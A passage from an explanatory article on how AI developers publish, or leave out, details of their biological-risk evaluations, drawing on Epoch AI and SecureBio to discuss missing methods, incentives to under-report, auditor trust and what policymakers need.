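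However, companies also leave out details that wouldn't be dangerous to publish. Epoch AI gives the example of the range of possible scores in Anthropic's trial on acquiring weapons, which would help readers interpret the result but be of little use to a terrorist. Companies often omit how they elicited the model's abilities, whether they thought the effort was sufficient, and who did the red-teaming. Epoch AI points out that companies also have a reason to test or report too little.

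A company that publishes more also exposes itself to more criticism. Readers could question Anthropic's fivefold threshold only because the company had disclosed it. Epoch AI reviewed eight companies in mid-2025 and found ten biological evaluations in the report on Claude Opus 4 and four in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini. It found no published information about such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A reader who counted only worrying results might have concluded that the companies that tested most had the most dangerous models.

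SecureBio suggests that developers publish detailed descriptions of their methods and share sensitive tests privately with outside auditors, who could repeat them. This would help, but the public would have to trust the auditors, some of whom take money from the companies they assess. Some outside evaluations have also withheld the names of the models. Withholding names may help an institute get access to the models, but readers cannot tell which release a result applies to.

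Epoch AI also asks who the tests are for. A policymaker may need to know only which model was tested, how hard the tester tried and how the result compared with what people could do without the model. Another scientist would need enough detail to find flaws in the method. A company could give policymakers much of what they need without revealing any test questions. Before testing, it could also publish what result would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, so that outsiders could check whether it followed through.
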